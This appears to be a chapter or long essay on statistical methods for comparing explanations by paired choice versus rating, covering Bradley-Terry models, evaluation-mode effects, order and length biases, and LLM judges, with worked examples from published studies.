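The model that most researchers now use is a close relative. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who applied it to chess in 1928. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. If A and B have scores $a$ and $b$, then

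$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a-b)}}$$

The formula replaces the bell curve with the very similar logistic curve, and Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually give much the same results. The logistic version is easier to work with by hand because the gap $a - b$ is the logarithm of the odds that A wins. Adding successive gaps therefore means multiplying their odds.

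Take the tenure explanation as A and the charges explanation as B, and add a third, C, which lists the raw column names and values from the company's database. Say that A beats B in 70 of 100 choices and B beats C in 60 of 100. The odds are 70/30 = 2.33 and 60/40 = 1.5. Multiplied, they give odds of 3.5 for A over C, which is a probability of 3.5/4.5, or 78 per cent. If C has a score of 0, B has 0.41 and A has 1.25. (Thurstone's formula also predicts 78 per cent.)

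Hamilton and colleagues recount an argument that helps explain the multiplication. One reader compares A with B, and another compares B with C. If A and B both win, which happens with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, the result counts as a win for A over C. If both lose, which happens with probability 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, it counts as a win for C. Other results don't count. A wins 0.42/0.54 of the cases that count, which is again 78 per cent.

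The scores show how far apart the items are, as well as their order. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* gives the example of golden lion tamarins, small monkeys that liked raisins and mealworms almost equally and egg, the next food on the list, much less. A ranking alone would give the order of the three foods but leave out the difference between those gaps.

### When a single scale doesn't fit

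So far nobody has compared A with C. Suppose another 100 people do, and they split 50 to 50. Even allowing for chance in all three counts, this result is about 3.5 standard errors from the prediction of 78. Chance would produce a mismatch that large less than once in a thousand studies.

Fitting the model to all three counts anyway gives B and C the same score, even though 60 of 100 people picked B over C. When every pair has had the same number of choices, Bradley-Terry scores depend only on total wins, and B and C each won 90 of their 200 choices, while A won 120. The fitted model predicts 60 picks for A over B, 60 for A over C and 50 for B over C, but the actual counts were 70, 50 and 60.

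Perhaps readers choose between two paragraphs by how familiar the facts are, but some pick whichever is shorter when they compare a paragraph with a list. A single number per explanation can't capture both criteria.

Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, describes three grades of consistency for such triples. If most people pick A over B and most pick B over C, *weak* stochastic transitivity requires that at least half pick A over C. *Moderate* transitivity requires that the share picking A over C be at least the smaller of the other two shares, here 60 per cent, and *strong* transitivity requires that it be at least the larger, here 70 per cent. An even split between A and C would therefore satisfy only the weak version. The standard Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models imply the strong version.

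In *Scaling preferences using probabilistic choice models*, Kattner and Gast (2022) ran these checks on choices from 145 people, who saw every possible pair of 20 abstract paintings and picked the one they liked better. They looked for *circular triads*, where someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. People averaged 39 of these, compared with about 285 expected from random picking. Kattner and Gast excluded one person who had 279 and was probably choosing at random. In the pooled choices, 18 per cent of the triples broke strong transitivity, but only 2 of 1,140 broke the weak version. The Bradley-Terry model still fitted well, because sampling error alone breaks strong transitivity fairly often when items are close together.

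For faces, however, the Bradley-Terry model failed when 196 people chose between photographs of men and women (p = 0.003). It fitted well once Kattner and Gast analysed male and female participants separately. Thurstone had warned that his own model was safe for a group only if the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices". Explanations could easily split people too, for instance into readers who like numbers and readers who skip them. A researcher who suspects such a split should also fit the groups separately.

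Pooling readers' choices can produce a cycle even when each reader's own ranking is consistent. If a third of readers rank the explanations A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two thirds pick A over B, two thirds pick B over C, and two thirds pick C over A.

Kattner and Gast also concluded that people liked the most popular painting over 16 times as much as the least popular, which reads too much into the model. The 16 is the odds that someone would pick the most popular painting over the least popular, not a measure of how much more they liked it. At those odds, the model predicts that about 94 per cent of people would pick the favourite from that pair, and 137 of 144 (95 per cent) did.

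### Several choices from each person

The coin-toss test assumes that every pick comes from a different person, but each participant usually makes several. Someone who likes short explanations will probably pick the shorter one every time. As with ratings, repeated picks by one person add less information than picks by new people would.

The usual remedy is *mixed-effects logistic regression*, which Rossberg and colleagues used for their telephone explanations. Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that person $i$ picks the charges explanation when the pair concerns customer $j$. Then

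$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1 - p_{ij}} = \beta + u_i + v_j$$

Here $\beta$ is the general leaning towards the charges explanation, $u_i$ is how far person $i$'s leaning differs from $\beta$, and $v_j$ is the corresponding difference for customer $j$. The researcher assumes that the $u$'s and the $v$'s each follow a bell curve centred on zero, uses software to estimate their spreads, and then tests whether $\beta$ differs from zero.

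Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5, the $u$'s have a standard deviation of 1 and customers make no difference. A typical person picks the charges explanation 62 per cent of the time. Someone whose $u$ is one standard deviation above average picks it 82 per cent of the time, and someone one standard deviation below picks it 38 per cent of the time. The average across everyone is about 61 per cent, slightly closer to an even split than the typical person's share. The logistic curve has a variance of π²/3, or 3.29, so the intraclass correlation is 1/(1 + 3.29) = 0.23. Here it measures how much people differ in which explanation they favour, whereas in ratings it mostly reflects how much they differ in generosity.

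A similar term can account for a habit of clicking the left-hand option. Cattelan describes the same approach in sport, where the term accounts for home advantage.

### Too many pairs

A set of $k$ explanations has $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, so three explanations give 3 pairs, ten give 45, and twenty, the number of methods in PASTA, give 190. The people who judged all 190 pairs of paintings finished the whole session in about 12 minutes, but explanations take time to read. At 20 seconds a pair, 190 pairs would take over an hour. Cattelan thinks one person is unlikely to judge every pair when there are more than ten items.

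The models can build a scale without comparisons of every pair. In the example above, they placed A and C on the same scale before anyone had compared the two. Hamilton and colleagues give the condition for this to work. However one divides the explanations into two groups, someone must have picked an explanation in each group over one in the other. If nobody has compared explanations across the two groups, nothing connects their scores. If one group has won every comparison with the other, the best-fitting gap between their scores is infinite.

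A study can easily leave out links by accident. *Perceptually Aligned Evaluation of Style Transfer* (2026) is about programs that repaint one picture in the style of another. Its first 17,568 choices compared different programs' versions of the same picture in the same style, so they couldn't put all the images on one scale. A second round of 17,040 choices compared images across pictures and styles. Similarly, a study that only compares two explanations of the same customer can show which method wins for each customer, but not whether one customer's explanation is clearer than another's.

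The choice of pairs also matters. If A beats B by 97 picks to 3, two more picks for A raise the estimated gap from 3.5 to 4.6, whereas at 55 to 45 they raise it only from 0.20 to 0.28. Very lopsided pairs are therefore a poor guide to the exact size of the gap. In *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification*, Haak and Schaer (2025) simulated judges comparing 1,000 texts and found that pairing texts with similar scores always worked better than pairing them at random. Their baseline used 12,000 of the 499,500 possible comparisons and produced a ranking that had a correlation of 0.92 with the true order. Dropping clear winners and losers along the way reduced the number of comparisons to 4,759 and lowered the correlation only to 0.89.

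The method that took the least work in the simulation had judges rank lists of ten texts. Haak and Schaer counted ranking each list as as much work as five comparisons, which may be fair for a language model. A person would probably find ranking ten explanations much harder than making five choices.

### People who see no difference

Some readers will find the two explanations equally clear, but a forced choice makes them pick one. Suppose that of 100 people, 45 find the tenure explanation clearer, 15 find the charges explanation clearer and 40 find them equally clear. If those 40 pick at random, the tenure explanation gets about 65 votes. If they all pick the tenure explanation because it is shorter, it gets 85, and the extra 20 votes are due to its length.

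An even split among 100 people could mean that none of them sees a difference or that two groups of 50 have opposite preferences. Showing each person the same pair again later, with the sides swapped, helps tell these cases apart. People with a real preference will mostly repeat their choice, and people who guessed will change it about half the time.

A study can instead offer a "no preference" button. *Perceptually Aligned Evaluation of Style Transfer* left it out so that participants couldn't give up on difficult pairs too early. When a study does include the button, the models can account for it by assuming that people press it when their impressions of the two items differ by less than some threshold, and estimating that threshold from the data.

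Cattelan shows how much difference this makes with the choices of 303 students in Vienna, who said which of two foreign universities they would rather visit. Between London and Paris, 186 chose London, 91 chose Paris and 26 had no preference. Splitting the undecided votes equally gives London an estimated 66 per cent, while the model with a threshold gives London 61 per cent, Paris 28 and no preference 11. The ranking of the six universities is the same either way. Between Milan and Barcelona, however, 67 students had no preference, which a forced choice would have hidden. Researchers should offer a no-preference button if they want to know whether readers notice any difference, but it matters much less if they only need a ranking.

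### Ranking lists of concepts

Barua, Widmer and Hitzler (2024), in *Concept Induction using LLMs*, applied the Bradley-Terry model to explanations from three sources. They used 45 pairs of image groups, such as eight pictures of bakeries and eight of apartment buildings. Each explanation was a list of seven concepts meant to describe what the first group had and the second lacked. For each pair, people wrote one list, and the language model GPT-4 wrote another from labels of the objects in the pictures. The program ECII made the third from the same labels by searching Wikipedia's categories for those that fitted one group and not the other.

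Barua and colleagues recruited 300 people online. Each saw 15 pairs of image groups and, for each, made all three possible comparisons between lists. Five extra questions set a sensible list against random words, and Barua and colleagues excluded the 35 people who failed more than one of these. (They report that 253 people failed none and 22 failed one, which adds up to 310 with the 35. As 265 people remained, the 253 is probably a slip for 243.)

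| Comparison | Picks | Winner's share |
|---|---|---|
| Human over ECII | 3,282 to 693 | 83% |
| Human over GPT-4 | 2,762 to 1,213 | 69% |
| GPT-4 over ECII | 2,514 to 1,461 | 63% |

These totals give a rough check of whether one scale is enough. Multiplying the odds that human lists beat GPT-4's by the odds that GPT-4's beat ECII's gives a predicted win rate of about 80 per cent for human lists over ECII's. The actual rate was 83 per cent, which is close enough for the ranking.

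Barua and colleagues calculated separate scores for each of the 45 pairs of image groups, with ECII's score fixed at zero. The human lists averaged 1.77 and GPT-4's averaged 0.72, but GPT-4's scores varied widely, falling below ECII's in 12 pairs and above the human score in nine. For supermarkets against restaurants, 59 of 83 people preferred GPT-4's list to the human one, but only 11 of 90 did for hotel rooms against cockpits. Anyone using GPT-4 for this job would need to know about such failures, which can't be seen from the average.

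Barua and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's concepts are more comprehensible than ECII's, but they asked people which list "better represents" what the first group of images has and the second doesn't, which is a question about accuracy. GPT-4 listed "Public Transport" for pictures of beauty salons, for example, and a reader can understand that concept but reject it because it's wrong. The ranking reflects how well people thought the lists fitted the pictures, and clarity may have played only a small part.

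### Finding out what people prefer in an explanation

A ranking of whole explanations doesn't show why people preferred the top one. Market researchers answer this kind of question with *choice-based conjoint analysis*. They treat each product as a bundle of attributes, vary several attributes at once across many choices, and estimate each one's *part-worth*, the amount it adds to the product's score. When the method is applied to explanations, an explanation's score is the sum of its part-worths, and the difference between two scores gives the probability that someone picks one explanation over the other, much as in the Bradley-Terry model.

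In *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021) asked people to choose between two explanations of why somebody had seen an online advert or been refused a loan. One explanation was always a counterfactual, and the other ranked the most important features. Some rankings listed only features that favoured the decision, while others also listed features that counted against it. The explanations cited three or six features, which were either specific (a particular website) or general (sports websites). In the first study, 216 people each made six choices about adverts and six about refused loans.

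| Attribute | Advert | Refused loan |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | −0.44 | 0.13 |
| One-sided ranking | 0.77 | −0.03 |
| Two-sided ranking | −0.33 | −0.10 |
| Six features rather than three | ±0.32 | ±0.46 |
| Specific features rather than general | ∓0.17 | ±0.34 |

(In the last two rows, the upper sign belongs to the option named first.) For an advert, a one-sided ranking of six general features scores 0.77 + 0.32 + 0.17 = 1.26, and a counterfactual with three specific features scores −0.93, so a typical person should pick the ranking about 90 per cent of the time. For refused loans, the formats did not differ significantly. A second study of 960 people confirmed that people preferred rankings to counterfactuals when the bank had granted the loan but not when it had refused. This makes sense, because knowing what would have changed the decision is of much use only to a refused applicant.

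Ramon and colleagues asked people to imagine being a fictional customer and say which explanation they would prefer, so the part-worths measure what people want from an explanation, or what they think someone else would want. People may well prefer six reasons to three because six seem more thorough, even if three are easier to follow. Researchers who care about clarity could use the same design but ask which explanation is easier to understand.

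### No zero point

Adding 5 to every Bradley-Terry score changes none of the predictions, because they depend only on the differences between scores. The researcher chooses where to put zero, and Barua and colleagues gave ECII a score of zero. Cattelan points out that two people can make the same choices even if one likes every item and the other likes none. Because each study sets its own zero, scores from two studies can't go on one scale unless the studies share at least one item.

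The telephone company therefore can't tell from a score of 1.25 whether customers will understand the tenure explanation. The company could include a well-understood explanation in the comparisons as a reference point, but it would need another method to establish that people understood that one.

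## What changes when two explanations are seen together

Experiments on buying and hiring have found that seeing a second option changes how people judge the first, sometimes enough to reverse their preference. The Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models instead assume that each explanation has one typical level of clarity, whether a reader sees it alone or beside another. If that were true, choosing between two explanations would use the same judgments of clarity as rating them, but without the scale and its thresholds.

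### The dictionary with the torn cover

In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students to imagine they were studying music and wanted a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both and said how much they would pay for each. The rest saw only one and believed it was the only one in the shop.

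Students who saw both dictionaries offered more for the bigger one, which had a torn cover (t = 7.11, p < 0.001). Among students who saw only one, the smaller, intact dictionary got higher offers. The evidence for that second difference is weak (t = 1.69, p = 0.1), but the evidence for a change between the two conditions is much stronger (t = 4.56, p < 0.001). Everyone answered in dollars, so the answer format can't be the cause. The conditions differed in whether people judged the options side by side (*joint evaluation*) or one at a time (*separate evaluation*).

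Hsee's explanation is that few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. Students who see only one dictionary therefore go by the cover, while those who see both can compare the numbers of entries. Under this *evaluability hypothesis*, a feature that is hard to judge alone counts for more when an alternative is present.

Hsee found the same pattern when students set salaries for two programmers. One had better grades but had written only 10 programs in the required language, while the other had written 70. In the averages reported in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999), students who saw both programmers offered the experienced one $33,200 and the one with better grades $31,200. Students who saw only one programmer offered an average of $26,800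 to the experienced one and $32,700 to the one with better grades.

The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from an experiment that eliminated the reversal. Two CD players differed in how many discs they held and in a measure of sound distortion that few people understand. Some of the 202 students learned only that lower distortion was better, while others also learned the range of distortion values on the market.

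| What students knew about distortion | How they saw the players | Offer for better sound, 5 discs | Offer for poorer sound, 20 discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower is better | Together | $228 | $204 |
| Lower is better | Alone | $212 | $256 |
| The range on the market | Together | $222 | $186 |
| The range on the market | Alone | $222 | $177 |

Once students could tell whether a distortion figure was good, they no longer needed the second player to see it.

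Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one dinner set valued a set of 24 intact pieces more than a set with those 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one. Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023) repeated experiments from that series in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*. SIPS's *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a conference abstract, gives the results for 403 people. In all three experiments listed, people judging the options separately favoured the lesser one, by 0.99, 0.32 and 0.76 standard deviations. There was weaker support for the opposite preference when people judged the options together.

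### Jargon beside plain words

A clumsy phrase, such as a contract that is "not One year", puts a reader off even if she sees only one explanation. The number of reasons is harder to judge without a comparison. Both telephone explanations cite five features, and a reader who sees only one of them can't tell whether five is thorough or skimpy. So an explanation with more reasons than another but one clumsy phrase might get the lower rating and still be chosen when the two are shown together.

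Seeing two explanations together makes some technical terms more noticeable, but not all. A reader who has never met a word will notice it even without an alternative. But she probably half knows "tenure", works out the rest from "18 months", and gives the explanation a 4. When she also sees a version that reads "has been a customer for only 18 months", "tenure" looks like needless jargon, which may decide her choice if the two texts otherwise match.

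This is an extrapolation from studies of dictionaries and CD players, but a study could test it directly. One group would rate the version with "tenure", a second the plain version, and a third both versions side by side. If the evaluability hypothesis holds for wording, the ratings of the two versions should differ more within the third group than between the first two.

The third group would also help to explain results like those of Rossberg and colleagues on the telephone data, where ratings showed no clear difference but choices did. Going from rating single explanations to choosing between pairs changes both what people see and how they answer. Side-by-side ratings change only what people see. *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* separated these two changes for gambles. Choosing and pricing gave the same order of preference as long as people saw the gambles in the same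 way, but the order changed when people went from evaluating the gambles separately to evaluating them jointly.

### Differences that matter only to the person choosing

Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, argue that people choosing between two things overestimate how much some differences will matter, because they usually go on to live with only one of them. They asked students to imagine that they had written a book of poems and that it had sold 0, 80, 160 or 240 copies. Students who saw all four scenarios expected their happiness, on a scale from 1 to 9, to average 3.34 at 80 copies and 8.54 at 240. Among students who saw only one scenario, the averages were 7.14 and 7.86.

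However, the gap between no buyers and 80 buyers was large even among students who saw only one scenario. They averaged 2.18 for no buyers and 7.14 for 80, because they knew without a comparison that selling nothing was bad. By this account, choosers exaggerate differences of degree, but not the difference between good and bad.

In another of Hsee and Zhang's experiments, students chose between recalling a failure while eating a large chocolate and recalling a success while eating a small one. About 65 per cent chose the failure and the large chocolate. Among students who were given one combination without knowing about the other, those who recalled a success were much happier than those who recalled a failure (2.41 against −0.71 on a scale from −4 to 4).

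In *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* (2021), Anvari, Olsen and colleagues repeated two of Hsee and Zhang's experiments with 824 people. They reproduced the poetry result, but not the result of a similar experiment on reading lists of pleasant and unpleasant words. The bias is probably real in some settings, but it may not affect every comparison.

If this effect applies to explanations, a large majority for one text could overstate how much it helps readers. For example, 80 per cent of people might pick a version of the charges explanation that rounds 1,740.70 to "about 1,700", but a customer who gets only one version may find either equally easy to understand. Replacing a word she doesn't know is more like going from no buyers to 80, and should help her even if she never sees the alternative.

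### The prominence effect

In 1988, Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic described another difference between choosing and judging. They compared choice with *matching*, where people see two options with one value missing and fill it in to make the options equally attractive. The most important attribute counts for more in choice than in matching. This difference is called the *prominence effect*.

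Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, extended this to other ways of answering. People favoured the option that was better on the most important attribute more often when they chose between options or said how strongly they preferred one than when they matched options or gave them a value in money. Results from rating scales fell in between.

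Suppose readers care most about familiar words and somewhat less about brevity. The charges explanation has slightly more familiar words, since most people have seen a bill, but it is 43 words long and the tenure explanation is 30. A reader who has to choose between them can decide on familiarity alone and pick the charges explanation. If she rates them instead, she is more likely to give the tenure explanation some credit for being short. Side-by-side ratings wouldn't remove this difference, because it comes from the way people answer. Asking "how much clearer is A than B?" instead of "which is clearer?" probably wouldn't either, because strength-of-preference judgements behaved like choices.

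### Which setting matches use

Someone whose bank refuses her a loan gets one explanation, as does an employee who looks up why a customer might leave. Separate evaluation is closer to their situation, and a difference that appears only when people see two explanations together may never affect them.

Comparison suits some other subjects better, such as art. In *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art*, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and colleagues (2025) got conflicting results from ratings and forced choices, and argue that comparison is closer to how people encounter art. That is reasonable for art in a gallery, but few people browse explanations that way.

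Hsee and colleagues treat joint and separate evaluation as two ends of a continuum. Someone who rates several explanations in a row can remember the earlier ones, so her later ratings are partly comparisons. Evaluation is purely separate only when each person sees a single explanation. Real users' evaluations aren't always purely separate either, because an employee who reads fifty explanations a day soon learns what a good one looks like.

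A judgement made under the conditions of real use can still be wrong. The dictionary with 20,000 entries may well be the better buy, but students who saw it alone couldn't know that. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, points out that the experiments don't settle whether either kind of evaluation is reliable. Someone who reads only one explanation can't tell that it leaves out a factor, but may notice the omission after reading a second explanation that mentions it. A researcher can better predict how clear users will find an explanation by showing each person only one. An editor choosing between two drafts has good reason to compare them, because comparison reveals flaws that reading one draft alone would miss.

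### Left and right, first and last

People who see a pair may favour one side of the screen or whatever they read last, but the effect seems to be small. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which collected human judgements of chatbot answers, people favoured the later answer by 5.1 percentage points, or roughly 52.5 to 47.5. *Interactive and Iterative Peer Assessment* (2022) looked at students who had given several projects the same grade and then compared them in pairs. It found no sign that they favoured the projects they had seen last (p = 0.91), and a similar result for those they had seen first.

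In a large study, even a small order bias can make readers appear to prefer one explanation when they don't. If the tenure explanation always came second and readers had no real preference, 2,000 choices would put it about 2.2 standard errors ahead, enough to pass the usual test of significance. Studies can correct for this by *counterbalancing*, which means showing the tenure explanation first to half the readers and second to the other half, so that the bias helps each explanation equally.

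Counterbalancing also makes real preferences look smaller. Suppose a quarter of readers always click on the left and the rest pick the tenure explanation 70 per cent of the time. If each explanation appears on the left half the time, the tenure explanation gets 0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × 70 = 65 per cent of the choices.

Repeating pairs with the sides swapped can reveal people who follow position. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) sets out the logic for language models, and it applies equally to people. A reader who responds only to the texts, and picks the tenure explanation with probability *p* each time, changes her mind with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than one half. A reader who ignores the texts and clicks on the left with probability *q* picks the same side twice, and so switches explanations, with probability

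$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

Suppose a rater sees the same pair of explanations twice, with the sides swapped, and chooses without regard to what they say. She will switch explanations 50 per cent of the time if she has no favourite side, and 68 per cent of the time if she clicks on the left 80 per cent of the time. A switching rate well above half therefore suggests that position is affecting her choices. A lower rate could come from ordinary indecision or a mild position habit.

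*Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) repeated 15 pairs in reverse order for its human participants and calculated each person's share of biased pairs. These shares need to be compared with chance, because someone guessing at random would pick the same side twice in about half the pairs.

### Longer explanations and familiar words

A longer explanation looks more complete, and comparison makes the difference in length obvious. Ramon and colleagues estimated part-worths, which measure preference rather than clarity. With everything else equal, these imply that people would choose an explanation with six features over one with three about 65 per cent of the time for adverts and 72 per cent for refused loans.

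Researchers can deal with this by matching the explanations for length, for instance by trimming the charges explanation from 43 words to about 30. They can also let the length vary and estimate its effect:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta + \lambda\,(L_A - L_B)$$

Here *p* is the probability of picking explanation A, $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the lengths in words, and $\beta$ is the preference for A at equal length. If $\lambda$ were 0.03 and $\beta$ were zero, the charges explanation would still get about 60 per cent of the picks because it is 13 words longer. The length difference has to vary across pairs, because if the charges explanation were always 13 words longer, no analysis could separate $\beta$ from $\lambda$.

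Length matching can also hide a fault that the study should find. If one method's explanations confuse people because they are long, shortening them removes the source of the confusion. A study that compares methods as people will use them should leave the length unchanged and report it.

Familiar wording causes a similar problem. A reader may pick the charges explanation because she recognises "monthly charges" from her own bill, even if she understands the tenure explanation just as well. A study of which features to cite or how to arrange them should use the same words for the same facts in both explanations, while only the words should differ in a study of vocabulary.

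### When the two seem equal

Position and length have the most influence on readers who see no difference in clarity, because they need another reason to choose. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, when two answers had the same helpfulness score, people showed a consistent preference in 45.5 per cent of cases. The scores may have been too coarse to register a real difference, but preferences would also be consistent if everyone broke ties by picking the longer answer.

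Showing people the same pair twice, with the sides reversed the second time, gives an estimate of how many are guessing. If guessers switch their choice half the time and nobody else switches, the share of guessers is twice the switching rate. For example, if 20 of 100 readers switch, about 40 were guessing. The repeat should come after several other pairs, or people will remember their answer.

If a reader always chooses the longer explanation, repeating the comparison won't reveal it, because she will choose the same one again. Researchers can detect this preference only by matching or varying the lengths of the explanations.

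### A plausible story about the wrong strategy

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, explained the behaviour of simulated rescue workers. An engineer clears rubble and a medic treats the victims underneath. The engineer might follow a "search" strategy, exploring every room before clearing anything, or a "rescue" strategy, clearing rubble as soon as they find it. An engineer who sets off down a corridor could be following either strategy.

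Zhang and colleagues' method, Path, trains a decision tree to imitate the agent, extracts the rules that led to the current action, and has a language model turn them into prose. A rival method, State, gives the language model examples of what the agent did in various situations. With State, the language model tended to describe the agent as following the rescue strategy. A human expert checked explanations of ambiguous situations in which the agent was actually searching, and found that Path identified the strategy in 90 per cent of cases and State in none.

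The participants were 29 university students. In one task, they predicted the agent's next move before and after reading an explanation. The odds of a correct prediction were 14 times as high with Path as with State. If 40 per cent of predictions were right with State, for example, about 90 per cent would be right with Path. The estimate is rough, with a range of about 6 to 33 times based on the reported standard error. The odds were also four times as high with Path as with no explanation. Together, these ratios suggest that people predicted worse with State explanations than with none.

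In the other task, participants compared explanations in pairs, in random order, and marked on a five-point scale which was more helpful for understanding the agent's next action. They could mark the middle, so this wasn't a strict forced choice. They showed no significant preference between Path and State (r = 0.06 over 81 comparisons), but they preferred explanations by a human expert to Path (r = −0.41), although people did not predict significantly better with one than with the other.

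In interviews afterwards, some participants said they knew the State explanations did not match the agent's strategy but liked them as much or more, because they could be valid for an agent with a different strategy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people accept explanations too readily. It may also be that some participants judged how well each text made sense, although they were asked about this agent.

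Seeing a second explanation helps people judge visible features of the two texts, such as length, wording and number of reasons, but not whether either text is true of the agent. Participants spotted false statements no better than chance could explain, so even seeing an accurate explanation beside an inaccurate one didn't reliably help them identify the inaccurate one.

### When the judge is a language model

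Researchers increasingly use language models as judges. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested whether irrelevant features sway these judges more when they compare two answers or when they score each answer separately from 1 to 7. They first recorded which of two chatbot answers the judge preferred. Then they had another model rewrite the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, without changing the facts, and asked the judge again. The preference flipped about 35 per cent of the time when the judge compared the answers directly, but only about 9 per cent of the time when the preference was based on separate scores.

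Coarse scores may be part of the reason. When Tripathi and colleagues used answers of equal quality, the judges gave identical scores in 85 to 93 per cent of cases, but declared a tie in only 2 to 7 per cent of direct comparisons. A small influence that leaves a score unchanged can still change a choice. Coarseness doesn't explain the whole difference, though. In a further test, one answer followed all the formatting instructions and the other broke some of them but had an assertive tone. The tone made pairwise judgements much less accurate, particularly when the worse answer broke only one or two instructions, while single scores still identified the better answer.

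People might behave similarly, and Tripathi and colleagues cite earlier evidence that assertive answers appeal to human judges too. But there are good reasons not to apply the 35 and 9 per cent figures to people. All four judges were open models from the Llama and Qwen families, and each scored alone. A study with human raters has to combine scores from strict and generous people, and their different response styles add errors that a single model's scores don't have. A model can also score each answer with no memory of the last one, while people remember what they have just read.

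Language models also differ from people in how they judge pairs. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four model judges each made forced choices on 1,200 pairs, seeing every pair in both orders. They picked the same position both times in 24 to 53 per cent of pairs, depending on the judge. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 5.1 points for people, because some of the repeated choices reflect indecision, but *HelpSteer2-Preference* describes the human bias as far smaller than that of model judges.

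Finally, Tripathi and colleagues told the judges in the formatting test to consider only whether an answer followed the instructions, so an assertive tone was irrelevant. It is harder to say what counts as a distraction when judges are assessing clarity. Extra words can make an explanation harder to follow or supply a step the reader was missing, so a judge who changes her mind because of them may be right.

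## Which format detects smaller differences

A small change of wording usually makes an explanation only slightly clearer, and a study that collects too few judgements may miss the improvement. A format's *sensitivity* is how small a real difference it can detect with a given number of judgements.

### What a choice leaves out

When a reader rates two explanations, the difference between her ratings gives some idea of how much clearer she found one than the other, while a choice between them shows only which one she found clearer.

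To see how much this costs, let $d$ be the true gap in clarity and $s$ the standard deviation of the noise on the difference that a reader perceives. If $n$ readers could report their perceived differences exactly, the average would estimate $d$ with a variance of $s^2/n$. If they choose instead, the share who pick the clearer explanation is $\Phi(d/s)$, as in Thurstone's model. When the gap is small, this share is close to a half and has a sampling variance of $1/(4n)$. A small increase in $d$ raises the share by $1/(s\sqrt{2\pi})$ times as much. Converting the share back into an estimate of $d$ therefore gives a variance of

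$$\frac{1}{4n} \times 2\pi s^2 = \frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{s^2}{n}$$

The variance from choices is about 1.57 times the variance from exact reports, so a choice carries only 2/π, or about 64 per cent, of the information in the difference between two ratings. That share falls as the gap grows, to about 34 per cent at a split of 90 to 10, although a gap that large is easy to detect.

Forced choices can still detect smaller differences than ratings if people judge less noisily when they compare. If comparing multiplies the noise in ratings by $c$, the variance from choices becomes $c^2 \times \pi/2 \times s^2/n$. This is smaller than the variance from ratings, $s^2/n$, only when $c$ is below $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8.

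Suppose 60 per cent of readers would pick the tenure explanation. A researcher needs about 194 independent choices to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this preference at the usual 5 per cent threshold. If ratings are as noisy as choices, 122 readers who rate both explanations would give the same chance. For a 55 to 45 split, the researcher would need about 783 choices or 497 readers who rate both.

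If different people rate the two explanations, differences in how strictly they rate add noise that choices avoid. With an intraclass correlation of 0.4, the researcher then needs about 204 pairs of ratings instead of 122, which makes choices slightly more efficient. The two formats are equally efficient at a correlation of 0.36.

| Design | People | Answers | Texts read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person makes one choice | 194 | 194 | 388 |
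| Each person rates both explanations | 122 | 244 | 244 |
| Each person rates one explanation (intraclass correlation 0.4) | 408 | 408 | 408 |

These figures assume that a rating records the reader's whole impression, but a five-point scale loses some of it. With thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, a rating near the middle keeps about 91 per cent of the information, which raises the break-even point for noise from 80 to 84 per cent. Ceiling effects remove much more information. Paul rates so generously that his ratings of the two telephone explanations together keep only about 65 per cent, barely more than a forced choice would.

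Ratings become more efficient relative to forced choices as the number of explanations grows, because each rating of an explanation helps compare it with all the others. If every reader rates ten explanations and the noise is equal, a study that spreads choices evenly over all the pairs needs about 1.4 times as many answers as a rating study to reach the same precision. Each choice also involves two texts, so readers have to read about 2.8 times as much text.

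### Whether comparing reduces the noise

Anyone can turn two ratings into a choice by checking which is higher. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) point out in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* that this guarantees ratings do at least as well as choices only if people are equally noisy in both formats. They tested that assumption with seven tasks, each done by 100 online workers. Some workers estimated a number for each item, such as a person's age in a photograph. Others saw the items in pairs and picked the one they thought had the larger number.

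To compare the noise, the researchers converted the numbers into choices and counted how many were wrong, with a tie as half an error. For the two tasks without right answers, they counted how often workers disagreed with each other. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, give these results:

| Task | Errors when choosing | Errors when giving numbers |
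|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% |
| Relevance of images to a search (disagreement) | 31% | 35% |
| Quality of advertising taglines (disagreement) | 44% | 42% |

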